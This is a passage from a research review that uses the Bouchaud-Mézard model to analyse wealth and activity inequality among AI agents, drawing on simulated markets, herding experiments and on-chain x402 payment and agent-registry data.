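Correlated shocks keep agents' wealth more equal, and Qian's second experiment shows how closely copies of one model can move together. Twenty copies of Claude Opus 4.8 chose among 16 positions on a line over 18 rounds. One position had a fixed bonus, and another, towards the far end, had the highest basic payout. Agents could see their neighbours' positions and earned extra for standing with them.

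In all 72 runs, the group gathered at or near a single position. The variance of the agents' positions never exceeded 4.85, compared with 21.25 if they had scattered evenly, and it was zero in more than half of the runs. When the bonus and the basic payout were similar in size, chance determined where the whole group settled. Under one such setting, seven groups settled near the highest basic payout and one settled at the bonus position.

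If wealth had depended on that choice, the whole population would have become richer or poorer together, with little change in relative wealth. But the game rewarded agents for agreeing, so it probably overstates how similar their decisions would be elsewhere. It also tracked positions instead of wealth and gives no figure for the correlation between returns. The football bets are evidence against near-perfect correlation, because copies of Claude Opus 4.6 given the same matches and data built different betting systems, with results ranging from a 45% loss to a 22% gain.

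### How fast agents pass money on

*But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?* (Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun, 2026) describes a simulation of Lakeside, a district of Pokhara in Nepal. Its 100 agents work shifts, buy food and can pay one another. Some own businesses and may set prices and wages. Most runs used Qwen3.8-27B, a small model with downloadable weights. The software recorded every transfer. Money could enter only through tourists or a government account, and could leave only through that account. The paper analyses 91 runs, most of them two simulated weeks long.

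In nine runs, 20 randomly chosen agents received a grant of 5,000 Nepalese rupees (NPR). After 311 simulated hours, their gain relative to the other 80 agents was still 96.7% of the grant. In the mean-field case of the Bouchaud-Mézard model, exchange shrinks such a gap as e^(−Jt). Since 311 hours is 1.85 weeks,

J = −ln(0.967)/1.85 ≈ 0.018 per week

Purchases give a similar figure. Agents with the grant spent about NPR 200 more than the others, or 4% of the grant, which implies a J of 2.2% a week.

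Regmi and colleagues don't calculate J themselves, and an estimate of roughly 2% a week is very uncertain. Their test statistic implies a standard error of nearly six percentage points on the 96.7%, so the data are compatible with anything from no extra spending to a J of almost 10% a week. The experiment also gave every recipient the same sum, so it doesn't test whether rich and poor agents spend the same share of their wealth. Still, the agents spent little compared with human households, which spent between 20% and 50% of a windfall in studies the paper cites.

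If J is 2% a week, relative wealth would take about 50 weeks to forget its starting point, provided that μ is above 2. A two-week experiment could show hardly any of this. The wealth rankings are consistent with such slow change:

| Simulated weeks | Runs | Correlation between first and last wealth ranks | Agents who changed wealth quintile | Share held by the top 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9 | 0.964 | 21% | 58% |
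| 12 | 4 | 0.832 | 45% | 54% |
| 26 | 1 | 0.752 | 46% | 51% |

If the correlation fell as e^(−Jt), these values would imply a J of 1.8%, 1.5% and 1.1% a week. This is only a rough check, because rank correlations need not follow that formula and the last value comes from a single run. If agents changed places at random, 80% would end up in a different quintile.

In the 26-week run, the Gini coefficient fell from 0.674 to about 0.641 by week 10 and then stayed near 0.643. The Bouchaud-Mézard model has a Gini of 0.64 when μ is 1.5, but this match is not evidence for its mechanism, because the agents started out unequal and the simulation has no investment returns proportional to their balances. The richest 10% would also hold about 56% of the wealth in the model at the same Gini, compared with 51% in the town.

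The plateau does suggest that money wasn't spread equally. If agents had spent 2% of their wealth a week and shared the proceeds equally, without random returns, the Gini would have fallen to 0.55 by week 10 and continued to fall. An experiment with tourists suggests one reason it didn't. The runs with the most tourists had twelve times as many arrivals as the runs with the fewest, and 4.6 times as much business revenue. About 1.5 times as many businesses made sales, and each took in about three times as much. Wages were only 3% higher, which could be chance. The extra money therefore stayed with the businesses and their owners.

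Agents rarely used the tools that could have passed this money on. They called the price-setting tool about 18 times per run, out of about 28,000 tool calls, and only 0.3% of the 3,981 menu items changed price. Regmi and colleagues acknowledge that the menus make prices sticky by design, so the result may not hold in markets where agents have to quote a price for each sale.

Spending and mobility also depend on the language model. When the team replaced Qwen3.8-27B with gpt-oss-20b, the Gini coefficient rose by 5.8% and the share of agents who changed quintile rose by 62%. Removing the agents' memory had no detectable effect, although six matched pairs of runs per condition may have been too few to detect a small one.

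### Combining the two estimates

With J at 2% a week, the noise estimates for simulated businesses imply values of μ from 2.2 (a Gini of 0.47), based on Claude Opus 4.8's 30-day runs, to 45 (a Gini of 0.08), based on GPT-5.6 Sol's year-long runs. This range excludes the uncertainty in J, and it combines the spending of a small model in a town with the business results of much larger models. These figures are too imprecise to predict whether a population of AI agents would have a heavy tail.

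A better estimate needs J and σ² from the same economy. Researchers could let the agents in a simulated town invest their balances at random percentage returns, measure both quantities from the transaction records, and then check whether μ rises when the agents spend more.

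## Experiments on whom agents choose to deal with

In the Bouchaud-Mézard model, fixed coefficients J_ij determine whom each agent pays. AI agents choose whom to pay, and their choices can concentrate income on a few sellers even if every agent earns the same returns and spends the same share of its wealth. Researchers have studied such choices in problem-solving teams, chains of recommendations and simulated markets.

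### Unequal activity among identical agents

Venkatesh and Cui (2026), in *Do Agent Societies Develop Intellectual Elites?*, provide the closest evidence that anything becomes concentrated among identical agents, although they measured reasoning activity, not money. They ran teams of 8 to 512 agents on coding, planning, reasoning and question-answering tasks. All agents in a team had the same language model (GPT-4o-mini in the main experiments), basic prompt and tools. Each team used one of seven kinds of communication network, which determined whose output each agent could see. They recorded more than 1.5 million interactions across about 98,000 runs.

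The agents produce claims, such as proposed solutions. Other agents then revise a claim, contradict it, merge it with others or delegate part of the work. A claim and everything that follows from it form a cascade. Most cascades stay small, but a few grow very large. For five measures of size, Venkatesh and Cui found density exponents between 2.16 and 2.71, so μ, which is one less, lies between 1.16 and 1.71. For the total number of events in a cascade, μ was 1.22. The density exponents varied more across individual combinations of task and network, from 1.82 to 3.07.

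They compared a power law, a lognormal, an exponential and a truncated power law, in which an exponential factor cuts off the largest values. The truncated power law fitted best on all five measures, but it doesn't describe the very largest cascades well. For total events, the fit starts at 8 and the cut-off is 57, so the power law covers less than a tenfold range. With these values, a sample of this size would almost never contain a cascade of more than 500 events, yet the largest had 1,320. The data probably combine groups of runs with different cut-offs.

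These exponents describe cascades. For the agents themselves, the paper reports shares of the total activity:

| Agents in the team | Share of the most active 10% | Gini coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 17% | 0.20 |
| 32 | 21% | 0.25 |
| 128 | 23% | 0.31 |
| 512 | 29% | 0.39 |

The paper also lists a "top-1" share of 4% for teams of eight. This can't be the most active agent's share of the work, which must be at least 12.5% in a team of eight.

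A Gini of 0.39 corresponds to a μ of about 2.8 in the mean-field Bouchaud-Mézard model, where the top 10% would hold 31%. A gamma distribution, which has an exponential tail, gives 26% at the same Gini. The reported share, 29%, lies between the two, so we can't tell from it whether activity per agent has a heavy tail. Venkatesh and Cui also compared the shares with perfect equality, but chance alone would produce a Gini of 0.28 if agents contributed independently at random, four times each on average.

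Two results are evidence against the Bouchaud-Mézard mechanism. First, the Gini was 0.20 in a team of eight and 0.39 in a larger team, whereas the model's Gini doesn't depend on population size once the distribution has settled. Small samples understate the Gini, but that effect would lower 0.39 only to about 0.34 in a team of eight. Second, denser networks increased concentration. The most active 10% did 32% of the work when every agent could see every other, and 17% when the agents formed a chain. In the Bouchaud-Mézard model, concentration is lowest when all agents trade with each other and highest when they trade along a line.

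Venkatesh and Cui explain the concentration by preferential attachment to claims. If claim i has already attracted x_i events, an agent works on it next with probability

x_i^β / Σ_j x_j^β

At β = 0 every claim is equally likely to attract the next event, and at β = 1 the probability is proportional to past activity. The estimates for four language models ranged from 0.07 to 0.16, so a claim with ten times the activity of another was only 17% to 45% more likely to attract the next event. In the standard model of preferential attachment, a β this far below 1 doesn't produce a power law. Activity was more concentrated in conditions with a higher β (correlation 0.97), but reinforcement this weak is unlikely to produce the heavy tail alone. Another possible source is in the paper's growth model, where cascade sizes vary enormously whenever each claim triggers about one new claim on average.

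Activity also differs from wealth in that an agent doesn't spend its past contributions or pass them on to others, so nothing in these teams corresponds to the exchange rate J.

### Shared taste and herding

Preferential attachment is much stronger when agents can see what others have chosen. In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) had populations of agents recommend songs. Each population used one of 13 language models, and its agents had personas that differed in age, gender, country and favourite genres. Each agent saw 48 titles, picked four, read their lyrics and decided which to recommend.

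For each model, 1,440 agents chose without information about the others. Another 16 groups of 720 agents chose one after another and saw how many recommendations each song already had. Eight of these groups saw the songs in random order (weak influence), and eight saw the most recommended songs first (strong influence). The table shows the average Gini coefficient of the songs' shares of recommendations. Reasoning models work through a problem before answering.

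| Models | Choosing alone | Weak influence | Strong influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 13 | 0.446 | 0.706 | 0.794 |
| Five reasoning models | 0.528 | 0.657 | 0.722 |
| Eight non-reasoning models | 0.395 | 0.737 | 0.838 |

The study follows Music Lab, a 2006 experiment in which people listened to songs by unknown bands and could download them. People who chose alone produced a Gini of 0.187, while the agents produced 0.446. Copying can't explain the agents' result, since they didn't see how often others had chosen each song. The result suggests that agents built on one model share a taste and favour the same few songs, even with different personas. If such agents were buying services, some sellers would have far more customers than others from the first day, before popularity could reinforce itself.

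The size of the gap between people and AI agents is uncertain, because the agents judged different songs and read lyrics instead of listening. Hashemi and colleagues therefore prefer to compare how much social influence raised the Gini in each group. Weak influence raised it by 0.260 among the AI agents and 0.153 among people, and strong influence raised it by 0.348 among the agents and 0.311 among people.

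Repeating the experiment shows whether agents agree because they share tastes or because they follow each other. When agents chose alone, two random halves of them favoured almost the same songs in almost the same proportions. Under social influence, groups with the same model and the same songs produced different winners. The effect was most extreme in Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model. Under strong influence, the songs' shares among its first 30 agents had a correlation of 0.998 with their shares among all later agents, but only 0.118 with their shares among agents who chose alone.

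People corrected early chance outcomes more reliably than the AI agents did. In 15 of the 16 human groups, the second half of the downloads matched independent taste better than the first half did. Among the AI agents, the average change in this match was close to zero under strong influence. More capable models departed less from their independent choices, so the strongest models may herd less than these averages suggest.

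Agents can recommend a song for free, however many recommendations it already has. Sellers in a market, by contrast, may run out of capacity or raise their prices.

### Crowded sellers

*When Shippers Become Algorithms* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) simulated a freight market with 50 AI buyers and 20 carriers. The buyers ran on models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Each day for 30 days, every buyer ranked three carriers for one load, and the highest-ranked carrier with spare capacity took it.

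On the first day, up to 38 of the 50 buyers ranked the same carrier first. The most common first choice was the same for all three companies' models, and it changed when the researchers drew a new set of carriers. The buyers had no shared history yet, so this agreement is another case of shared taste. Much of it may reflect real differences between carriers in price and reliability.

The market then spread demand. A carrier that had to turn loads away raised its price, up to a limit, by 20% a day if demand was three times its capacity. Buyers responded by trying cheap carriers that had no ratings yet, and these carriers earned ratings from the work. Showing each carrier's remaining capacity reduced concentration by a third and doubled the buyers' surplus. Showing carriers' popularity had no clear effect, unlike in the song experiment. Mixing buyers from the three companies didn't clearly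 help either.

Concentration also depended on how many carriers each buyer could see. For two of the three companies' models, it rose steeply once the list exceeded about ten carriers, but it stayed flat for Anthropic's Claude. For those two, more possible partners meant more concentration, as in the reasoning teams but unlike in the Bouchaud-Mézard model. When every buyer sees the same long list, shared preferences can lead them all to choose the same seller.

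Popular sellers don't necessarily become rich. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026) compares simulated markets of LLM agents with an earlier experiment on people. Sellers who had any customers averaged 2.5 to 4.0 in the AI markets, compared with 1.5 to 1.6 in the human ones. But average profit per seller was lower in the AI markets in every treatment, and sometimes negative.

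### First offers and better negotiators

In Microsoft's Magentic Marketplace, one agent acts for each customer, searching for restaurants or building contractors, asking questions and paying. Another acts for each business and sends offers. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) found that customers' agents accepted the first offer between 60% and 100% of the time, depending on the model and the market. In many cases they almost never accepted the third. The paper reports a 10- to 30-fold advantage for answering first, but in its least biased case, GPT-4.1 hiring contractors, the rates were 60% and 13.3%, a ratio of 4.5. A business's place in the search results mattered little for the leading models.

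This bias concentrates sales only if the same business keeps answering first, which gives it a lasting advantage unrelated to price or quality. If response times vary at random, identical businesses sell equally often in the long run. Bansal and colleagues warn of an arms race for speed, which would favour businesses that can afford faster systems. They didn't test whether sales concentrate this way over time, because neither the agents nor the market changed in response to earlier rounds.

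Better negotiation can also give an agent a lasting advantage. For Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), 69 employees each received $100, and AI agents bought and sold their belongings for them. In the run whose deals were carried out, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. In two of the other three runs, each person was randomly assigned either Claude Opus 4.5 or the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 as their agent.

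People with Opus completed 2.07 more deals on average than people with the other model. When the same item sold in both of these runs, once through each model, it sold for $3.64 more through Opus. In an estimate from all four runs that also accounts for the buyer's model, the gain from using Opus was $2.68 for a seller and $2.45 for a buyer, each about an eighth of the $20.05 average price. Participants didn't notice, and rated the fairness of deals by the two models at 4.05 and 4.06, where 4 is fair to both sides.

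Each person bought and sold nearly three items per run, so the better model was worth roughly $14 through better prices alone. This gain depends on the number of items traded, not on wealth. Someone with $1,000 to spend wouldn't have had ten times as many belongings to sell. The gain therefore resembles extra income more than a higher percentage return. Bernard and colleagues showed that lasting differences in percentage returns can produce condensation, but a fixed extra income can't. This distinction would disappear if agents could reinvest their gains in more and more deals.

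### Agents that both buy and sell

In most of these experiments, buyers and sellers are separate, so a popular seller doesn't spend its income on other agents. In *Diagon* (Liu, Shang and Jin, 2026), agents can spend what they earn on hiring one another. The market has 25 agents with equal starting funds, and the work includes data analysis and document editing. The agents differ in which of five language models they use and which of five sets of skills they have. No agent may do its own tasks, and each chooses contractors by price, reputation and proposed approach.

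Some agents became mainly buyers and others mainly contractors. Agents also formed pairs that hired each other. Stable pairs fit the Bouchaud-Mézard model quite well, since a lasting relationship amounts to a fixed J_ij. They also keep money circulating between the same agents, which makes condensation easier on a sparse network.

The rest of the market fits the Bouchaud-Mézard model less well. Rewards depend on the task rather than the agent's wealth, whereas the model assumes gains proportional to wealth. Every six rounds, the market also removes the poorest agent and copies the richest. We therefore can't use the final distribution of wealth to test the formula for μ.

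*Market-Bench* (2026) shows how wealth can lead directly to further sales. Its agents bid for supplies at auction and then sell goods, so agents that succeed early have more money for later bids, while those that fail early run short. The Gini coefficient of wealth rose from 0.07 to 0.21, and the combined market share of the four largest sellers rose from 23% to 33%, but no monopoly formed. The benchmark compares different language models, so differences in ability may explain part of the increase.

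### Partner choice as a changing J_ij

The Bouchaud-Mézard model can always represent partner choice by letting J_ij change over time, because dividing each payment by the payer's wealth gives coefficients that reproduce any payment record. But Bouchaud and Mézard derived μ = 1 + J/σ² for coefficients that don't depend on anyone's wealth or past sales, so whether the formula still holds depends on how agents choose partners.

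Shared taste is easy to absorb. Suppose all agents spend the same share J of their wealth and divide it among sellers in the same fixed proportions p_i, so that J_ij = J p_i. In a population of N agents, relative wealth then follows

dw_i/dt = (η_i(t) − m − σ²) w_i + J(N p_i − w_i)

The only change from the mean-field equation is that N p_i replaces 1. Each agent's wealth fluctuates around its own average, N p_i, with the same tail exponent as before. A fixed extra income has the same effect, so it can't cause condensation. Without random returns, wealth becomes exactly as unequal as the sellers' shares of spending. If the songs in the strong-influence groups had been agents that earned and spent money in these proportions, their wealth would have had an average Gini of 0.794.

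Preferential attachment can determine the tail of the wealth distribution even if buyers choose sellers by past sales rather than wealth. Popularity then has its own power-law tail, and if popularity changes slowly, wealth across the whole population has the smaller of two exponents, popularity's or the model's. The model gives μ = 2 when J = σ². If 10% of payments go to new sellers and the rest follow past sales, popularity and wealth both have an exponent of 1.11. A moderate change in J or σ² would not change that exponent, so the formula would fail even though every agent still had random returns and spent a fixed share of its wealth.

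Choices that follow wealth can be more disruptive. Suppose a seller's share of all spending is proportional to w_i^β, the rule of Venkatesh and Cui with wealth in place of activity. The income term in the mean-field equation changes from J to J w_i^β/⟨w^β⟩, where the angle brackets denote the population average. The outcome depends on whether β is below, equal to or above 1:

- Below 1, a very rich agent's income is still small compared with its spending. The tail exponent stays at 1 + J/σ², but the rest of the distribution becomes more unequal.
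- At exactly 1, every agent earns as much from sales as it spends. Exchange no longer moves wealth from rich to poor, and inequality grows as if the agents never traded.
- Above 1, richer agents earn more than they spend, so a small lead grows even without random returns.

For β below 1, the method that gave the mean-field Gini still works, and the result is

Gini = 2 I_½((μ − 1)/(1 − β), μ/(1 − β)) − 1

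The table applies this formula at J = σ².

| β | Tail exponent μ | Gini coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0.50 |
| 0.16 | 2 | 0.53 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.63 |
| 0.75 | 2 | 0.77 |
| 1 | No stable distribution | Rises towards 1 |

If buyers responded to sellers' wealth as weakly as agents in the reasoning teams responded to past activity, the model would need hardly any correction. At β = 0.75, it would still predict the tail exponent but badly underestimate the Gini. At β = 1 or above, trade no longer limits inequality, so partner choice replaces the model's mechanism. Burda and colleagues found a similar problem in their adaptive network, where poor agents lost their partners unless they received support.

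None of these experiments measured β for money. Even if buyers never see a seller's balance, wealth can attract them if the seller spends it on faster replies, a better negotiating model or larger bids. Capacity limits and rising prices reduce β among the largest sellers, as in the freight market. These effects may be weaker for agents that sell data, since a seller can deliver the same file to any number of buyers. Researchers could estimate β by giving extra money to some of a set of otherwise identical sellers, letting them spend it as they choose, and comparing their later sales with those of the others.

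## What payment records of deployed agents show

The largest public record of payments by AI agents shows far more inequality than any of the experiments, but about 85% of those payments stayed within groups of linked wallets. In *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, Ling and colleagues counted the x402 payments on Base, a blockchain that Coinbase built, from 17 September 2025 to 23 June 2026. They found that 491,587 wallets made 136.7 million payments to 116,781 recipients. The payments totaled $44.1 million, an average of 32 cents each.

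### How unequal the payments are

The ledger doesn't label x402 payments. Each one records that the payer signed an authorisation, but other services use the same kind, so Ling and colleagues kept only authorised transfers relayed by one of 30 known facilitators. The choice of rule affects the dollar total most. All authorised USDC transfers on Base in the period came to $772 million, while everything sent by any address that had ever relayed such a transfer came to $42.3 billion.

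They also counted payments on a second blockchain, Solana. That count is less exact, because Solana doesn't record the authorisation.

| | Base | Solana |
|---|---|---|
| Number of payments | 136.7 million | 49.5 million |
| Value | $44.1 million | $9.0 million |
| Gini of payments made per payer | 0.987 | 0.985 |
| Gini of dollars paid per payer | 0.989 | 0.981 |
| Gini of payments received per recipient | 0.998 | 0.995 |
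| Largest recipient's share of payments | 23% | 65% |
| Wallets needed to make half of all payments | 112 | 271 |
| Wallets needed to receive half of all payments | 3 | 1 |

The recipients' Gini alone rules out the mean-field case as a description of these payments, because in that case every agent receives the same income.

### Payments within linked groups

Operators have reasons to pay themselves, because public rankings order services by number of payments and facilitators cover the blockchain's transaction fees. Ling and colleagues estimate that anyone could reproduce all 136.7 million payments and that the facilitators would pay the fees, about $356,000.

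Ling and colleagues tested for fake trading by checking whether the money reached anyone outside the group of wallets that sent it. The usual signs don't help here, because genuine AI agents also make tiny, identical payments around the clock, and legitimate platforms also fund many customers' wallets from one treasury. They traced where payers got their money and where recipients sent it, then grouped wallets that shared a dedicated funder or whose addresses ended in the same unlikely string of characters. They didn't count exchanges and other services that fund unrelated wallets as shared funders.

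| Group | Evidence on the ledger | Share of payments | Share of value | Average payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fictitious | A wallet paid itself, or the money never left a closed group | 21.20% | 54.08% | 82 cents |
| Internal | Payer and recipient belong to one linked group, but some money leaves it | 63.78% | 16.82% | 9 cents |
| Unattributed | No link found between payer and recipient | 15.02% | 29.09% | 63 cents |

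Most of the fictitious payments came from three wallets. They paid themselves 27.1 million times in November 2025 and all stopped within the same two seconds.

The largest internal group belongs to the payment gateway lnpay. A funder put in $10,000 and gave 337 wallets either $40 or $50 each. These wallets made 31.6 million payments to a single hub, averaging 1.3 cents, and 98% of the $415,765 that the hub received went back to the funder. Because one funder supplied the money and took it back, the wallets had no separate fortunes to gain or lose, although their nearly equal starting funds make them look like the identical agents of the Bouchaud-Mézard model.

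Only the fictitious payments are certainly artificial. An internal payment could reflect real work that a platform does for its customers and records elsewhere, although it still isn't a payment between independent parties. In some of the linked groups, shared funding is the only evidence connecting the wallets. If all of those wallets were independent, fictitious and internal payments would make up 72% of the total instead of 85%.

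The unattributed payments may not be independent either. Seven people judged a sample of 500 payers by their behaviour, and Ling and colleagues trained statistical models on these judgements. The models flagged 88% of the 457,400 unattributed payers as similar to artificial traffic. This is weak evidence, because genuine agents behave like artificial traffic and the models would repeat any bias the judges shared.

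Estimates of the value of independent trade on Base range from $187,861 to $20.3 million. The upper figure includes every payment that isn't provably fictitious, while the lower one includes only unattributed payments to services listed in Coinbase's public catalogue. The true value could be below even the lower figure, because a payer with no visible link to a seller may still have a hidden one.

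### From 112 wallets to three operators

Payments are more concentrated by operator than by wallet. It takes 112 wallets to account for half of the payments, but only three operators: lnpay with 23.1%, a service called t54 with 21.7%, and whoever ran the self-paying wallets with 20.1%. These shares give two randomly chosen payments at least a 14% chance of having the same operator. Bouchaud and Mézard use the same kind of probability to measure wealth condensation.

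The relay addresses are misleading in the same way. Ling and colleagues counted 129, none of which dominates, but Coinbase's facilitator alone relayed 64% of all payments. Nine consecutively ranked addresses each carried between 3.24% and 3.26% of payments, which suggests that one operator's software was dividing traffic evenly among them.

Supply also looks broader than it is. The catalogue listed 25,163 services on Base in June 2026, but they belonged to only 811 recipient addresses. Of those addresses, 624 had ever received a payment, and 249 had earned at least $10. Two addresses accounted for 77% of the listings and had earned about $2,234 between them.

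### One-way payments

In the Bouchaud-Mézard model, every agent both buys and sells, so money it spends can come back to it through others. The x402 payments on Base mostly run one way. Their reciprocity is 0.025, which in such a sparse network means that about 2.5% of the links from a payer to a recipient have a matching link in the opposite direction. The network is also nearly bipartite, meaning that it divides into payers and recipients, with few payments within either group. The totals imply that only about 72,000 of the 536,690 addresses, or 13%, both paid and received.

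Most payments form stars, in which many wallets pay one hub and hardly anyone else. The 20 largest stars contain 93% of all payments. A typical pair of the 40 largest hubs has no payers in common. Chains in which A pays B and B pays C are rare.

If wealth followed these payments, it would collect at the hubs, as the theory of biased flows predicts for agents that sell without buying. In lnpay's star, however, the hub sends the money back to the funder in an ordinary transfer outside x402. The money's circulation therefore depends on an operator's decision rather than on each agent spending a share J of its wealth.

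Ling and colleagues point out that the customers of any metered service would produce a similar one-way network, so the pattern isn't evidence of fake trade, and the mismatch with the Bouchaud-Mézard model would remain even if every payment were genuine. Suppose all AI agents spend the same share of their wealth on data and model calls, which only companies sell. This spending doesn't change the agents' relative wealth, just as a capital tax wouldn't if its revenue left the economy. Inequality among the agents would then grow as if they never traded.

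### What the Gini would imply

If the mean-field case did describe these wallets, the Gini of their spending over a short period would equal the Gini of their wealth and would reveal J/σ². For values close to 1, the Gini formula that Menale and Toscani quote simplifies to

J/σ² ≈ (1 − Gini)/(2 ln 2)

The payers' Gini of 0.987 gives a J/σ² of about 0.01 and a μ of about 1.01. The Gini of dollars paid, which is closer to what the model describes, gives a J/σ² of 0.008.

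Taken literally, this would make σ² about a hundred times J. If agents spent 2% of their wealth on one another each week, the rough figure from the simulated town, their balances would typically have to grow or shrink eightfold within a week. If their returns were instead as noisy as those of Claude Opus 4.8 in the 30-day business simulation, an agent with $1,000 would spend only about 67 cents a month on other agents.

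The fitted distribution also overstates concentration at the top. At μ = 1.01, the top 112 of the 491,587 payers would account for about 93% of the total, but they made only half of the payments. Part of this mismatch could come from the formula, which assumes an unlimited population. Bernard and colleagues estimate that a population of this size already looks condensed at a μ of about 1.08, so its Gini coefficient isn't a reliable basis for inferring a value as low as 1.01.

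### Why the inference fails

A more basic problem is that the Gini coefficients describe payments over 280 days, not balances. The lnpay wallets kept recirculating the same money, so their payments far exceeded what they ever held. Owners can also refill a wallet that earns nothing. The payers' Gini of 0.987 is based on the number of payments, not their dollar value, so a thousand one-cent payments count for more than one payment of $100.

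The wallets aren't separate agents either, and an operator can raise or lower the Gini by changing how many it uses. Suppose 99 operators spend $1 each and another spends $100. With one wallet per operator, the Gini is 0.49. If the largest spender splits its payments equally among 100 wallets, every wallet spends $1 and the Gini is zero. If it instead keeps its main wallet and adds 900 others that spend one cent each, the Gini rises to 0.90.

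*The Same Ledger, Different Verdicts* (2026) describes a real case of this kind in another token, LINK. Fake giveaway contracts sent tiny amounts to hundreds of thousands of addresses, and 97.5% of all recipients in that period received only one transfer. The recipients' Gini rose to 0.999 and returned to its earlier level within a week, while the sum of squared shares of value barely changed. Many x402 wallets also see little use; Ling and colleagues found that 73% of payers were active on only one day.

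The Gini also changes when operators start or stop a campaign. The Gini of payments made per payer was 0.99 in the last quarter of 2025, 0.93 in the first quarter of 2026 and 0.97 in the second. Solving the model for J/σ² with these figures would give about 0.007, 0.056 and 0.023, but nothing suggests that agents traded more and then less. The self-paying wallets stopped in late November. Other fleets wound down in January, around the time Coinbase's facilitator started charging a fee per payment. The two events came too close together for Ling and colleagues to separate their effects.

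Between October 2025 and January 2026, the number of payments grew because the average number per payer rose from 23 to 832, even as the number of active payers fell from 175,234 to 14,581. The Bouchaud-Mézard model has a fixed population, so it doesn't account for changes in who takes part, which could alter the Gini even if J and σ² stayed the same.

Finally, Ling and colleagues did not fit a tail exponent, and even a Gini of 0.987 doesn't show that payments have a power-law tail.

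### Later counts

More recent counts confirm that the totals are weak evidence about AI agents. Hodge (2026) reports in *Who's Actually Paying?* that TRM Labs, a blockchain analysis company, found 198.9 million x402 payments worth $52.7 million on the Base, Solana and Polygon blockchains since May 2025. Hodge then removed self-payments, bulk flows from one or two payers, and sellers with fewer than ten buyers, which left $25.6 million.

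Only between 0.6% and 7.5% of this remainder, or roughly $150,000 to $1.9 million, appeared to come from AI agents. The higher figure counts any payer whose payments averaged less than a dollar and varied in size. The lower figure counts only those that also stayed active for months and either appeared in a public registry of agents or bought from more than one seller. Hodge concedes that these tests may miss agents that keep buying one service at a fixed price. The remaining $25.6 million also can't be used to measure concentration, because the screening removed the most concentrated flows and the smallest sellers.

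Chainalysis, another blockchain analytics company, published its own count on 14 October 2026. It found about 138.5 million x402 payments on Base by the end of September (Ishtiaque, 2026, *Coinbase’s x402 Records 138.5M Transactions*). More than 87% were for less than ten cents (Grigera Naón, 2026, *AI agents are on a shopping spree*).

The Chainalysis total is only 1.8 million higher than the one Ling and colleagues reached in June, but the data company Bitquery counted 9.7 million authorised payments on Base in August alone. In the earlier study, nearly all such payments on Base went through known x402 facilitators, so Chainalysis probably used a narrower definition. The two totals may therefore cover different sets of payments.

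Bitquery's *The x402 protocol moved $2.6 billion last month* (2026) also shows how much a single relationship can distort the totals. One wallet on Base made 13.2 million payments in 52 days to one address, which made only six payments itself. On Polygon, a few hundred wallets sent 5.7 million payments of exactly one cent to a few dozen others. These two flows made up 83% of the payments that Bitquery attributed to agents. Neither flow accounts for much of the $2.6 billion in the title, 88% of which passed through a contract that moves money between blockchains.

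Whether Solana looks like a concentrated network or a competitive market depends on which payments are counted. Ling and colleagues counted only payments through listed facilitators and found that one recipient received 65% of them. Bitquery counted all payments of a cent or less in which someone else covered the transaction fee, and found that no seller received more than 5.4% of them on the August day it sampled. Bitquery warns that its count also includes spam.

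### A rough look at the tail

The number of payments each seller received gives a crude estimate of the tail exponent, μ. Bitquery's data for July 2026 include 1,341 sellers on Base with at least 10 payments, 356 with at least 100, and 95 with at least 1,000. Each tenfold rise in the threshold divides the number of sellers by about 3.8, as expected from a power law with μ = 0.57.

Lifetime revenue has an even heavier tail. Ling and colleagues found 249 sellers in Coinbase's catalogue with at least $10, 97 with at least $100 and six with more than $100,000. These counts are close to a power law with a μ of 0.4 from $10 upwards.

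Both values are below 1, the threshold for condensation. The mean-field case can't explain this inequality in receipts, and simple preferential attachment never gives a μ below 1. The Bouchaud-Mézard model can produce such a tail on a sparse network with little trade, but only if money circulates among the agents.

A likelier cause is that operators decide how much to send to their own hubs. Ling and colleagues found that the highest-earning sellers in the catalogue were hubs of the fictitious and internal groups. A useful estimate would need to exclude those payments and combine the receipts of sellers with the same operator. It would also need each seller's exact receipts, since three thresholds aren't enough to tell a power law from a broad lognormal.

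Most sellers also disappear too quickly for the Bouchaud-Mézard model, in which agents are permanent. Of the 79,301 sellers on Base with fewer than ten payments in July, only 4.6% received any payment in August, compared with 97% of those with at least 1,000. The assumption of permanence might hold for the roughly 1,300 busier sellers, but the median seller in August was a newcomer with $2.50 in revenue.

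### Who owns the registered agents

Public registries let researchers count agents instead of payments. ERC-8004 is a standard for recording an AI agent's identity and customer reviews on a blockchain. In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) examined every agent registered on three blockchains up to 13 May 2026.

| Blockchain | Registered agents | Gini of agents per wallet | Share owned by the top 1% of wallets | Agents with a valid file and a live service |
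|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethereum | 32,343 | 0.733 | 58.5% | 3% |
| Base | 50,985 | 0.708 | 54.9% | 15% |
| BNB Smart Chain | 90,145 | 0.133 | 12.1% | 4% |

These figures measure how many registrations a wallet owns, not how much money its agents have. Most of the registrations don't lead to a working agent. The concentration on Ethereum comes largely from bulk registration, since 2.6% of the registration transactions created 48% of the agents. Platforms registered some of these agents for their users, so the Gini may overstate how concentrated ownership is.

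The low Gini on BNB Smart Chain could understate concentration, because one operator can register each agent from a new wallet. Operators there appear to use many wallets for reviews. Xiong and colleagues flagged 59% of the reviewing wallets on that blockchain as coordinated, and 91% on Base.

Reviews could cause preferential attachment if agents choose sellers by reputation. On Base, however, after Xiong and colleagues removed coordinated reviews, 87% of rated agents had no valid reviews left. Agents that trusted these ratings would reward whichever operator wrote the most reviews.

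### Twenty-two models on one platform

AITRAP, a platform launched in October 2026, is small enough for researchers to follow each agent. *Mechanism-Implementation Divergence in a Deployed LLM Agent Economy* covers its first nine days. Each of the platform's 22 places for agents runs a different language model, so the agents are not identical. They earn credits by adding steps to shared chains of reasoning. When an agent builds on another's step, 10% of the basic reward goes to the creator of the earlier step.

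The top four agents' share of the total activity score, a measure separate from their credits, fell from 97.2% on 19 October to 49.4% on 25 October, or to 56.7% if places that may have the same owner count as one. The top ten still had 92% to 93% after the drop, so activity spread from four agents to about ten of the 22.

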